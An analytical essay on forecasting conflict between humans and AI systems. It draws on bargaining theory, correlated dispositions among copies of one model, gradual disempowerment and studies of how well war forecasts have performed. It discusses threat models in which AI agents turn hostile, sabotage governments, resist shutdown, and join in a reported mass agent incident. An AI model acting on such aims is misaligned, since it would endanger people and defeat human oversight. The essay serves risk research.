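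AI systems that had no government and coordinated poorly could still wage a guerrilla campaign and disrupt the state. Goldstein therefore expects the form of the AI side to matter less than the strategic situation it faces. If the two sides disagree enough about who would win, no deal will be acceptable to both, whether the AI side is one agent or a federation of thousands.

This is a good argument about the incentives to fight, but a deal also needs someone to make it and keep it. A single agent can promise to leave the power grid alone, whereas a loose swarm may be unable to, because any group within it that dislikes the deal can keep fighting. Such a swarm could therefore start a war more easily than it could negotiate an end to one.

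Goldstein's proposals also suggest that form matters. He recommends building AI systems with a wide range of architectures, so that they think differently and find it hard to coordinate. He would also give each one a strong national identity as part of a human state. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. However, AI systems that can't coordinate an attack may not be able to coordinate a ceasefire either, which would leave humans with a weaker opponent but nobody to negotiate with.

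If this answer is right, a forecaster has to estimate both the balance of power between two parties and the chance that an AI party forms. Goldstein's steps help with the second estimate because the early ones, such as strikes, would be visible.

### Many copies of a few models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes ease of duplication as a fundamental fact about AI software. A developer pays the huge cost of training a model once and can then spread it over millions of copies. An AI population could therefore contain a vast number of agents but only a few dispositions.

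Suppose, to use invented figures, that a government employs 1,000 AI agents and each has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile. If these chances are independent, 10 agents would turn hostile on average. The chance of more than 20 turning hostile is less than 1 in 500, and the chance of more than 100 is less than 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. If all 1,000 instead share one disposition, which has a 1 percent chance of being hostile, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them turn hostile and a 99 percent chance that none do.

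The average number of saboteurs is 10 in both cases, so a forecaster who reports only the average will miss the difference. With independent agents, the government almost certainly has a few saboteurs, but it also has about 990 loyal agents to help catch them. Identical agents are probably all loyal, but if one is a saboteur, they all are, and the government has no loyal agents to help catch them.

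Real AI populations are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. The table adds a population of ten different models with 100 copies each, where each model has its own independent 1 percent chance of being hostile:

| Population | At least 1 hostile agent | At least 100 | At least 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent agents | 99.996% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10 models, 100 copies each | 9.6% | 9.6% | about 1 in 40 million |
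| 1 model, 1,000 copies | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Whether using a variety of models makes humans safer depends on how many hostile agents it takes to fight a war. If it takes 500, ten models are far safer than one. If 100 are enough, ten models are almost ten times as dangerous as one, because each additional model is another chance of getting a hostile one. Goldstein's proposal for diverse architectures works best if a hostile minority would be too small to do serious damage.

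Individual quirks tend to matter less in a large human population because people differ in temperament, upbringing and experience. A hothead in a ministry usually has cautious colleagues. If temperament has a standard deviation of σ and any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average temperament of n people has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 1,000 people and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average is about 3 percent of σ, so the average is very predictable even though the individuals are not. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 32 percent of σ, and adding more people will hardly reduce it. With perfect correlation, it is σ, and the average is as hard to predict as one individual. A quirk that would be particular to one official could therefore be shared by the whole AI side, in which case testing one model would also test the entire side.

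Neither humans nor copies fit these extremes exactly. Propaganda or a shared fear can turn millions of people hostile at once. Copies of one model receive different instructions, see different things and, as Jensen and colleagues found, often answer the same question differently. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in the Hugging Face incident the previous month, far more than a few deviants but well short of all of them. Whether there would be two sides depends largely on whether a single event, such as news of a planned shutdown, would trigger the same behaviour in every copy at once.

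Different models may also share tendencies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm so far has been small. But if developers all train on the same internet text, the chances of each of ten models being hostile may not be independent, and the estimate of one in 40 million could be much too low.

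To use this answer, a forecaster would count the distinct models in use, estimate how many of the deployed agents are copies of each, and look for shared training data and triggers. This may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents can develop goals that no individual member has, and testing a single copy would not reveal them.

### Humans and AI systems on both sides

A conflict might also put some humans and some AI systems on one side against others. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a scenario that Leonard Dung raised. In it, many extremely powerful AI systems exist, and the aligned ones, meaning those that share human values, keep the others in check.

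Their simplest model compares this with a world that has only one such system. Suppose the chance of alignment is 40 percent. With a single system, humans have a 40 percent chance of surviving. With a large population, about 40 percent of the systems are aligned, and if the two groups bargain peacefully, the aligned ones secure about 40 percent of the resources. Humans then survive and share in those resources. Anyone who dislikes risk should prefer this guaranteed share to a 40 percent chance of getting all the resources.

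Cappelen and colleagues list several reasons to doubt this result. The two groups might fight instead of bargaining, misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, and aligned systems might be less capable than misaligned ones. Another reason is that the 40 percent chance of alignment in the example of the 1,000 agents becomes a 40 percent share of the population only if the systems' dispositions are largely independent. If the systems are all copies of one model, either all or none are aligned, so having many gives no protection.

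Some humans might also side with misaligned systems. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) includes a story in which highly automated companies supply so much of what people need that many depend on them to survive. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down. The governments can't do so without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them, so they leave the companies alone.

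There are many more ways to form mixed coalitions than unmixed ones. With three states and three AI models, each acting as one party, there are 31 ways to divide all six into two sides, and only one puts all the states against all the models. If some can stay neutral, there are 301 ways, and 49 of them have only states on one side and only models on the other. These divisions are not equally likely, because a shared fear of AI could unite the states and a shared fear of being shut down could unite the models. But long-time rival states might value an AI ally against each other, so a forecaster needs some evidence before assuming that the conflict would be "humans against AI".

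The forecast depends heavily on the wording of the question. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems with their own aims will fight humans in a large-scale conflict by some date, and that only one such conflict in five would have all the humans involved on one side and all the AI systems on the other. Forecasters with these same beliefs could publish 2 percent if they read "humans against AI" strictly, or 10 percent if they count any such conflict.

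The broader reading makes more sense for most purposes, because a war can be just as dangerous if a few million people support the AI side. But it should exclude AI systems that merely carry out a government's orders. Those systems are the government's weapons, and a war between two governments that use them is a war between humans. An AI system that helps a rebel general in return for computing power of its own is closer to being a party. A forecaster should decide how to count such cases before giving a number.

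Mixed coalitions could make war more or less likely. In the bargaining model, a war against AI companies would do more harm if people depend on them, which leaves more room for a deal. But uncertainty about who will join which side makes it harder to judge who would win, so bargaining is more likely to fail for lack of information. A forecaster would need to know who depends on whom for income, security and computing power. Most of that evidence is at the national level.

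### Harm from competition that no party chose

In all these cases, somebody decides to fight. AI could also do enormous harm without anyone deciding to do it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the usual division of AI's dangers into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, because both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They wanted analysts to also consider how technology changes the incentives people face. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

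One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

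Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective, and researchers now speak of "structural risk". In the study of war, "structure" means something else, and Goldstein uses it for the balance of power between two parties. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it for the whole environment of incentives, including markets and office politics, as opposed to the choices of any one agent. Structural risk in their sense doesn't require two opposing parties or any violence.

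The two meanings sometimes overlap. If AI helped states find each other's nuclear submarines, a state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate first in a crisis. That would be a structural cause of war in both senses. But the war would be between human states, and AI systems might play no part in the fighting.

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out the steps. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times or someone wanders off and has to catch up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the concept as essentially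 the same as structural risk.

Critch's main example is a network of automated companies that he calls the production web. In one version, companies automate management first, and in another, engineering. Competitors have to follow or fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other, sell humans many cheap goods, and become too well defended and too necessary for anyone to stop. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive. Goldstein's forecaster can ignore who leads each party, but in Critch's example a forecaster can also ignore which companies are involved and which jobs they automate first.

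But competition does not fully explain the ending. If each company's AI systems served its owners, we should expect at least some of the systems to spend money on keeping those owners alive. The systems' aims may have drifted from the owners' aims, which is partly an ordinary failure of alignment. Or the owners may all want to slow down but be unable to agree to do so together, which is a bargaining failure among humans. Critch accepts that explanations in terms of agents and of competition can both be right, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

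Kulveit and colleagues explain more fully how humans could lose control gradually, even if no AI system seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of America's GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems replaced humans in these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after them, just as governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens.

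Their argument also covers people's ability to resist, which matters for forecasting conflict. Governments have had to worry that citizens might revolt and soldiers might refuse orders. Automated police and armies would weaken both restraints, and a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. The same process could therefore both give people more reason to fight and make them less able to.

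Humans who foresaw their own disempowerment would have an incentive to attack early, like the declining side in the two-round bargaining model, but it is unclear whom they would attack. There may be no AI side, and the owners of AI companies would be among those who gained. The economy might also seem to be doing very well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people remain wealthy while losing their influence over economic decisions. People in that position may see no reason to fight until it is too late.

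According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. A war that destroyed many data centres would interrupt it. Violent conflict and gradual disempowerment are therefore partly alternatives, and a forecaster should not treat their probabilities as independent.

Competition can also lead to violence, though often between states. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) emphasises feedback loops in which distrust speeds up the adoption of new technology, which creates more distrust. He points to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which all parties had considered unthinkable until Germany began it. He sees a parallel in today's debate about fully autonomous weapons.

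Kilian also notes that some researchers consider most AI risks to be structural. They may be right, but the category is too broad to support a prediction. A forecaster has to name a particular pressure, such as competition to automate the police, and a particular result.

### Which of these outcomes would be large-scale conflict?

Goldstein's definition requires violence that is large-scale, sustained and in pursuit of a goal. For a conflict between humans and AI, at least some of the AI systems must also be fighting for their own aims. Many of the outcomes above would fail one of these tests:

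| Outcome | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| Automated companies use up the resources that humans need | No, because nobody is fighting |
| Governments try to shut those companies down by force, and the companies fight back | Yes, with humans on both sides |
| Two countries' automated defences destroy both countries after a false alarm | No, because the AI systems are weapons of human states |
| Citizens revolt, and an automated army fights them for months | Only if the army is pursuing its own aims and not just the government's |
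| Humans lose their influence without resisting | No |

The false alarm comes from another of Critch's stories, a "flash war" in which each country has set its system to respond to any perceived attack with all-out retaliation. In a second version, humans receive the false warning and give the order themselves. Everyone dies in both versions, so a forecaster concerned mainly with deaths would have little reason to distinguish between them.

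Under this definition, the extinction of humanity might not count as a conflict. Someone could consistently put the chance of large-scale conflict with AI at 5 percent and the chance that humans permanently lose control without a fight at 25 percent. To estimate the second probability, that person would study how quickly firms and states replace humans and what might make them stop. A model of bargaining between two sides would be of little help.

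Some evidence should also move the two forecasts in opposite directions. If governments replaced most of their soldiers with obedient machines, a successful revolt would become less likely, so a forecaster might reasonably lower the probability of a long war between citizens and the state. The same change should raise the probability that humans lose control without such a war.

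## How forecasts of human wars have performed at each level

Nobody can yet score a forecast of conflict between humans and AI systems, so the only track record is that of forecasts of human wars. Schrodt (2004), reviewing *The Behavioral Origins of War*, dates the statistical study of war to the 1930s and 1940s. Since then, most researchers have tried to explain past wars and seldom tested their models on new cases. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, searched political science journals published since 2005. They found 283 articles that mentioned "out of sample" or "cross validation", compared with 3,151 that mentioned logistic regression, the standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event.

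This makes it hard to compare levels of analysis. Ray reports that quantitative researchers generally agree on comparing them by how strong a statistical relationship each cause has with the outcome. Vasquez similarly praised studies of pairs of states for "retrodicting" wars, which means fitting a model to wars that are already over. A cause can do well by both standards and still be of little use to a forecaster.

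### Which countries will clash next year?

Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, wrote that, to their knowledge, no sound statistical model using yearly data had ever given an international conflict more than a 50 percent chance. They tried to do better by forecasting new military disputes, in which one state openly threatens or uses force against another, whether or not war follows. The unit of analysis was a pair of countries in a given year, limited to neighbours and pairs that included a major power. A new dispute began in 976 of the 23,529 cases between 1947 and 1989, or 4.1 percent.

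They included causes from more than one level. A shared border, an alliance and unequal power describe the relation between two states, while democracy scores describe each state separately. They also counted the years since the pair's last dispute. They fitted two models to cases up to 1985 and tested both on cases from 1986 to 1989.

The logistic regression never gave any pair more than a 50 percent chance of a dispute, so it missed all 84 disputes in the test years. The other model, a neural network that lets the effect of each cause depend on all the others, caught 14 of the 84, but its published error rates imply that it also raised 14 false alarms. Both models therefore got the same number of predictions right, 2,398 out of 2,482.

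Beck and colleagues had expected the network to do better because they thought the causes of conflict hardly matter for most pairs of countries but matter a great deal for the few already at risk. If Swaziland or St Lucia became slightly less democratic, the chance of a war between them would not detectably change, whereas the chance of war between Iran and Iraq might fall sharply if both became slightly more democratic. A model that averages over all pairs would miss this difference. If the same is true of AI, a new law on shutting down AI systems might make no difference in most countries but a large difference in one where humans and AI systems were already close to fighting.

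The result also fits Gartzke's argument that outsiders can identify the dangerous pairs but do little better than a coin toss at predicting which of them will fight. The network narrowed 2,482 cases to 28, and a dispute broke out in 14 of those. It had given each of the 28 a more than 50 percent chance of a dispute, so a well-calibrated model would have been right more than half the time. But 28 cases is a small sample, and the network was predicting disputes rather than wars.

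The test also did not show that anyone can forecast disputes four years ahead. Beck and colleagues fitted the network to data up to 1985, but to score a pair of countries in 1989 they used later data that nobody had in 1985, including how long the pair had been at peace.

Other researchers disputed whether the network was better at all. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, which it classifies as a failure. In that attempt, de Marchi and colleagues (2004) found that neural networks did not perform substantially better than logistic regression or another simple method. Beck and colleagues replied in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* that the network improved on logistic regression as much as logistic regression improved on a model with no theoretical variables. This does not show that the network's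 improvement was large, because the second improvement could itself be small.

A later study shows how much the results depend on when a model gives a warning. Habtemariam, Marwala and Lagazio (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management*, used similar data for 1946 to 1992. They trained a neural network and a support vector machine, another method for sorting cases into two groups, on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases. They then tested both on the remaining 26,737 cases. Because they had trained the models on equal numbers of each, the models gave warnings much more freely:

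| Model | Disputes in the test | Disputes caught | False alarms | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, neural network | 84 | 14 (17%) | 14 | 50% |
| Habtemariam and colleagues, neural network | 392 | 297 (76%) | 6,881 | 4% |
| Habtemariam and colleagues, support vector machine | 392 | 295 (75%) | 5,431 | 5% |

Someone who would respond to a warning with a small step, such as sending a diplomat, might prefer one of the models in the lower rows, but someone who would mobilise an army should not. A headline such as "75 percent of conflicts predicted" therefore means little without the number of false alarms. Habtemariam and colleagues also chose their training cases at random from the same years as their test cases, so a model could be trained on data from 1971 and then tested on 1970. Their results are therefore not true forecasts, though they do show that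 the models can recognise a dangerous pair.

### Past conflict predicts better than power or democracy

Cranmer and Desmarais set a stricter test by forecasting, for each year from 1979 to 2001, which states would start a conflict with which others, using only data from earlier years. Some of their models used only the record of past conflicts, some used only the causes that researchers usually study, such as relative power, trade and democracy, and some used both. The conflict record included each pair's own history, as well as which states often started conflicts, which often came under attack, and which had recently fought the same enemies.

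They judged the models mainly by a measure called the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the share of warnings that come true, averaged as the forecaster moves from catching a few conflicts to catching them all. The best model scored slightly above 7 percent. If it had ranked the pairs at random, it would have scored well under 1 percent. (Cranmer and Desmarais describe the result as correctly predicting about 7 percent of the conflicts, which is not quite what the measure shows.)

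That best model used only the record of conflict over the previous five years. Adding variables such as power, democracy and trade usually made the forecasts worse, which suggests that the larger models were fitting chance patterns in the training data. Forecasts based on five years of history were much better than those based on one, but extending the history to ten years improved them little.

The usual causes did better on a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen conflict above a randomly chosen peaceful case. Many of the models appeared to be about 90 percent accurate by this measure, and those with only the usual causes beat those with only past conflict. The measure can make a model look better than it is when conflicts are rare. Habtemariam and colleagues' support vector machine scored 0.84, even though only 5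 percent of its warnings came true.

The two measures may give different results because they test different skills. Borders, distance and power may be good for ruling out the thousands of pairs that will never fight, which raises the ROC score. Past conflict may be better for picking out the few pairs most likely to fight soon. Cranmer and Desmarais didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results. If it is right, a forecaster could be good at identifying which pairs might fight but still poor at predicting which of them will fight next year.

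Their ranking of models is less certain than the overall pattern. They tried 36 combinations of four statistical methods, three sets of variables and three lengths of history, so the best one will look a little better than it really is. The methods' uncertainty ranges also overlapped, so the data don't show which method is best. The neural networks did worse than the simpler methods they were compared with, which gives some support to de Marchi and colleagues over Beck and colleagues.

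#### What it means that the model dropped relative power

Cranmer and Desmarais's preferred method shrinks the weight of any variable that adds little to the forecasts and can remove it. It regularly removed the ratio of the two states' power, and it also removed joint democracy, trade dependence, defensive alliances and whether a major power was involved. Shared borders and joint membership of international organisations did better.

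This result is roughly what the bargaining model predicts, although it looks bad for the structural view. In that model, war comes from disagreement about who would win or from a coming change in power, and the ratio of power in a single year measures neither. The result therefore counts against a simple balance-of-power forecast, but not against Goldstein's mechanisms. To test those, researchers would need data on how fast power was shifting and on who each side believed would win.

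The removal of joint democracy also does not refute the democratic peace. If two democracies have been at peace for fifty years because they are democracies, their record of peace already reflects that effect, so adding their form of government improves the forecast little. Cranmer and Desmarais warn that including past conflict can make it impossible to identify what caused what. Methods also differ in how much weight they give democracy. In Habtemariam and colleagues' neural network, democracy reduced predicted conflict more than any other variable did.

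The best evidence for a cause in the wider international system comes from a study that Cranmer published with two other colleagues in 2015. They measured how far the world had divided into close-knit clusters of states linked by trade, shared organisations and democracy. According to Cranmer and Desmarais, this measure added more to the predictions of a typical conflict model than all the standard variables combined. This is only one result, and the researchers who reported it had invented the measure. The measure also describes the whole world at once, so it should help more with forecasting when conflicts will be common than who will fight, and it can't be used in a model with only two parties.

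None of these models included the age, experience or temperament of leaders, so they don't show whether individual-level data would have improved the forecasts. Cranmer and Desmarais offer two explanations for their low scores. War may depend on so many small accidents that nobody can forecast it well, or researchers may have missed a major cause. They suspect both are partly true.

### Does a model that works in one place work in another?

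A forecast about AI would apply a model to cases very different from those it was built on. Researchers can study a smaller version of this problem in human history by checking whether a model works equally well in different regions and periods. Bennett and Stam did this in *The Behavioral Origins of War*, after combining variables from many theories of war in a single analysis. They argued that these theories are often partial explanations that belong together, so testing each one alone would be misleading.

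One of the theories was a game-theoretic model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman. Like Goldstein's model, it treats each state as a unitary actor that picks the move it expects to benefit from most. It predicted behaviour reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common when the model predicted war than when it did not. Overall, other variables predicted conflict better than the model did.

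Bennett and Stam concluded that the model assumes distinctly Western preferences. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the Americas are largely Western too. Another possible explanation is that the model leaves out civil war. The Americas and sub-Saharan Africa have each had fewer than half as many wars between states as Europe, but roughly as many civil wars. Leaders who worry mainly about rebels may respond differently to a foreign rival, and a model without rebels can't represent that. If so, the fault lies in the assumption that states are unitary actors, not in the assumption that leaders act rationally. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

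A structural model can work well in the region that inspired it but predict in the wrong direction elsewhere. This matters for AI because nobody knows whether relations between humans and AI systems would look more like those among European great powers or those between a weak government and its rebels.

Models can also become less accurate over time. Cranmer and Desmarais's models did best in the mid-1980s and around 2000, and did worse just after the Cold War ended. They recovered once the training data included conflicts from the new period. Forecasters of ordinary disputes can wait for a model to recover because new disputes arise every year, but forecasters of war with AI systems may not get a second period to learn from.

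### Civil wars and internal unrest

If AI systems rebelled inside a state, civil wars would be the closer comparison. Forecasters of civil war have mostly worked at the national level. In 1986, Ted Robert Gurr and Mark Lichbach tested Gurr's theory of why people rebel. They used data from around 1970 to forecast the days of protest and the deaths in protests in ten countries between 1971 and 1975. For many years few researchers followed their example.

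In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a relatively simple model that relied largely on a country's type of government. Cranmer and Desmarais report that it greatly improved predictions and cast doubt on many of the causes researchers had usually included. This is some of the best evidence for basing forecasts on institutions. It also fits the finding about wars between states that including more causes doesn't necessarily improve a forecast.

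The same year, Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke argued that causes can pass the usual statistical tests and still predict civil war poorly. Fearon and Laitin's figures on income show how this can happen. Spread evenly over the decade, they give a yearly chance of civil war of about 2 percent for a country near the bottom of the income range and 0.1 percent for one near the top. Income therefore makes a large difference, and we can be confident that it is real. But even for the poorer country, the best guess for any given year is "no civil war", which will be right about 98 percent of the time.

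Those figures could help a government decide where to send aid over the next decade, but they could not show which country would collapse next spring. Some forecasters have therefore turned to event data, which are counts of reported events such as threats, arrests and attacks. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis argued in 2020 that event data selected with the help of theory could forecast civil war over short periods better than the usual structural variables, which are slow-changing features of a country such as its income or terrain. Most of these structural variables belong to the national level in the sense used for wars between parties.

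In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (2021), Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward disagreed with Blair and Sambanis about the role of theory. They defended machine learning, in which a computer searches the data for patterns, as a good way to test theories. In their view, researchers should judge a theory by whether it improves forecasts, and should compare it with models that don't depend on it.

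However, even if event data clearly produced better forecasts, that would be only limited evidence about which level of analysis to choose. A rise in reported threats could reflect a change in the balance of power, an approaching election or a new general. Counting the threats would help a forecaster without showing which of these caused the rise. The count also becomes available only once trouble has begun, so it can't help much with a forecast for ten years from now.

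### Why experts missed the end of the Cold War

Some forecasts come from experts rather than statistical models, and experts who knew one country very well have also failed badly. In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, Singer asked why so few people in the West foresaw that the Soviet Union would abandon its rivalry with the United States. He was responding to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who had criticised international relations theorists, including Singer, for missing it.

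There was plenty of evidence inside the Soviet Union. Its economy was failing, much of its technology was outdated, its farms were unproductive and most of its citizens were discontented. But these problems were long-standing, so they gave little indication of when change would come. Singer thought the clearest sign was the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. More observers came to expect change during their first year in power, although American elites mostly remained cynical through 1985 and 1986.

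This is the best case in the record for the individual level, but it also shows that level's limits. A forecaster in 1975 could have known about the farms but not about the policies Gorbachev would adopt as leader. The information about individuals was more precise, but it became available only a few years before the event. Singer was also writing with hindsight. Nikita Khrushchev had tried to reform the Soviet system too, and anyone who took him as a sign that the rivalry would soon end was wrong.

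Singer had hoped that researchers with rigorous methods would see the change first, but he explained that few of them were looking. Most were searching for patterns that held across many states and a century or more of history, and one rivalry was a single case among many. A model of what states usually do is not designed to detect that a particular state is about to do something unusual. Singer had often discussed a study of how armed rivalries wind down, but he and his colleagues never carried it out.

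Singer was harsher about the intelligence agencies and their consultants. Analysts who questioned the official view of the Soviet threat risked their careers, while those who shared it received contracts and access to secrets. He also criticised himself. In 1985, he and several other scholars declined an invitation to a conference about Russia after the Soviet Union because they distrusted its sponsors. After reading the papers, he decided he owed the organisers an apology.

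A survey of experts can be less informative than its size suggests, because asking more experts, like asking more copies of one AI model, doesn't correct an assumption they all share. Singer doubted the value of pooling expert forecasts because the result may mostly measure how much the experts conform. Forecasters of AI conflict may also share assumptions, since they often work for AI companies or in the small community that studies AI risk.

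Singer's own forecast shows how hard it can be to grade an expert. In 1986 he described a scenario in which the United States launched a nuclear strike on the Soviet bloc in 1988, the Soviets chose not to retaliate, and the Cold War quickly ended. He later pointed out that he had predicted an abrupt end in the correct year, though through a very different sequence of events. The year is debatable, but if he was right about it, he would have scored well in a forecasting tournament that asked only for a date, even though a government relying on his scenario would have prepared for the wrong crisis.

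### Language models following a war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested AI forecasts during the first days of the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel, from 27 February to 6 March 2026. The war began after developers had finished training the models, so the training data could not contain its outcome, whereas it may contain the outcomes of older wars. Li, Li and Zhou point out that even experienced analysts find such events extremely hard to anticipate, citing Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement.

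Li and colleagues chose 11 moments in the conflict and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, they gave five models the news published up to then and asked for a probability for each question. They waited at least a week before checking whether each event had happened. A model's score was 1 minus its average error, so a perfect forecaster would get 1 and someone who always answered "50 percent" would get 0.5.

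The abstract reports that models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones. The averages point that way, but only weakly:

| Subject | Questions | Average score | Range across moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Escalation to new targets and countries | 13 | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
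| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.76 |

The models scored higher on questions about one of the political moments, Iran's new supreme leader (0.76), than on questions about one of the two economic ones, attacks on oil tankers and refineries (0.73). The economic questions may also have been easier. One was whether the attacks could lead to significant volatility in oil prices, which few people would have doubted. A fair comparison would need questions of equal difficulty.

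The score rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A model that answers "70 percent" has an expected score of 0.58, while one that answers "100 percent" has an expected score of 0.70. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, since giving the true probability produces the best expected score. Li and colleagues recognise that bolder models may look better than they are, and treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' arguments.

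Some later news may also have leaked into the earlier questions. One answer that Li and colleagues quote for 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their own timeline dates to 3 March. News organisations often update articles after publishing them, which might explain the leak.

On the day before the first strikes, all the models predicted that war was close, but they differed on whether the United States might still prefer sanctions and talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this unlikely because the military build-up was so large that backing down would damage American credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the negotiations. In this case, the build-up was a better guide than the reports. The models split in a similar way on whether Britain would join the war directly. Two cited its lack of warships in the Gulf,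 while Gemini gave more weight to opposition politicians who wanted to join.

These examples favour material constraints over what politicians say, but they do not clearly favour structure over politics, because the argument about American credibility was partly about politics. The models did worst after nine countries had become involved, when Li and colleagues asked whether the war would spread further and whether several countries would begin ground operations. The models averaged 0.55 on these questions, barely better than always answering "50 percent", and Claude scored only 0.35. Who joins would also be a central question in a war with AI systems if both sides could include humans and AI systems.

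### Forecasting a party with no record of war

In Cranmer and Desmarais's tests, the most useful predictor of human conflict was a recent history of conflict, which a forecaster of human-AI war doesn't have. Their model also could not handle newcomers, as an AI party would be, so they made forecasts only for pairs of states that had both existed in the previous year.

For example, one of their best variables is the number of conflicts that one state has recently started multiplied by the number in which the other has come under attack. An AI party that had never started a conflict would score zero against every opponent, whatever its abilities or aims, so the formula would rank it among the least dangerous parties in the world until its first attack. A low score makes sense for a state such as Switzerland, whose peaceful record may be evidence about its policies, but a lack of past conflicts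 isn't evidence about a party that didn't previously exist.

A shared border, another good predictor, has no obvious equivalent either. Forecasters are left with causes that did worse at predicting the next conflict, such as relative power and political institutions. These may still help identify which relationships could turn violent. But anyone who uses them to say that war with AI systems is likely in 2031, rather than 2030 or 2035, is claiming more precision than any of these studies found, even among states with long histories.

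Past conflict probably predicts so well because it reflects conditions that researchers can't measure, such as grievances, unsettled borders or distrustful armies. A forecaster could look directly for some of these in relations between humans and AI systems, for example in broken agreements, attempts to avoid shutdown or repeated disputes over computing power. Nobody knows how much weight to give these signs, because there have been no human-AI wars to compare them against.

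A first serious clash would change this. Among states, forecasts based on the previous five years of conflict were much better than those based on the previous year alone. A forecaster should therefore not treat a few quiet months after such a clash as evidence that the danger had passed.

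## What adding a level does to a forecast

Cranmer and Desmarais's forecasts of human wars usually got worse when they added relative power, democracy and trade to the record of past conflict. Adding a cause gives the forecaster more information but also more quantities to estimate, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of the information. Adding evidence from another level to a structural forecast of conflict with AI involves the same trade-off.

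### A test that might not work

Suppose a structural model puts the chance of conflict over some period at 5 percent, and a test of AI dispositions, perhaps a set of simulated disputes over shutdown, flags 70 percent of the cases that end in conflict and 20 percent of the rest. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 cases, 50 would end in conflict, and the test would flag 35 of them, along with 190 of the 950 peaceful ones. Conflict follows 35 of the 225 positive results, so a positive result raises the forecast to 15.6 percent. It follows 15 of the 775 negative results, so a negative result lowers the forecast to 1.9 percent. A forecaster who always says 5 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. Using the test lowers this to 0.0443, an improvement of about 7 percent.

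But the test may be worthless, flagging 20 percent of cases whether or not they end in conflict. The true chance of conflict is then 5 percent after either result, but a forecaster who trusts the test still forecasts 15.6 percent after a flag and 1.9 percent otherwise. The expected score rises to 0.0505, so trusting a worthless test worsens the score by almost as much as using a good one improves it.

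A forecaster can partly trust the test. Someone who thinks it equally likely to be good or worthless should expect it to flag 45 percent of conflicts, halfway between 70 and 20. The forecast then rises only to 10.6 percent after a positive result and falls only to 3.5 percent after a negative one.

| What the forecaster does | Score if the test is good | Score if it is worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
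| Ignores the test | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Trusts it completely | 0.0443 | 0.0505 | 0.0474 |
| Treats it as 50% likely to be good | 0.0450 | 0.0483 | 0.0467 |

Partial trust keeps about three-quarters of the possible gain and risks only about a quarter of the possible loss. Ignorance about leaders or AI systems is therefore a reason to give evidence about them less weight, but not to ignore it. This weakens Goldstein's case for working at the structural level alone.

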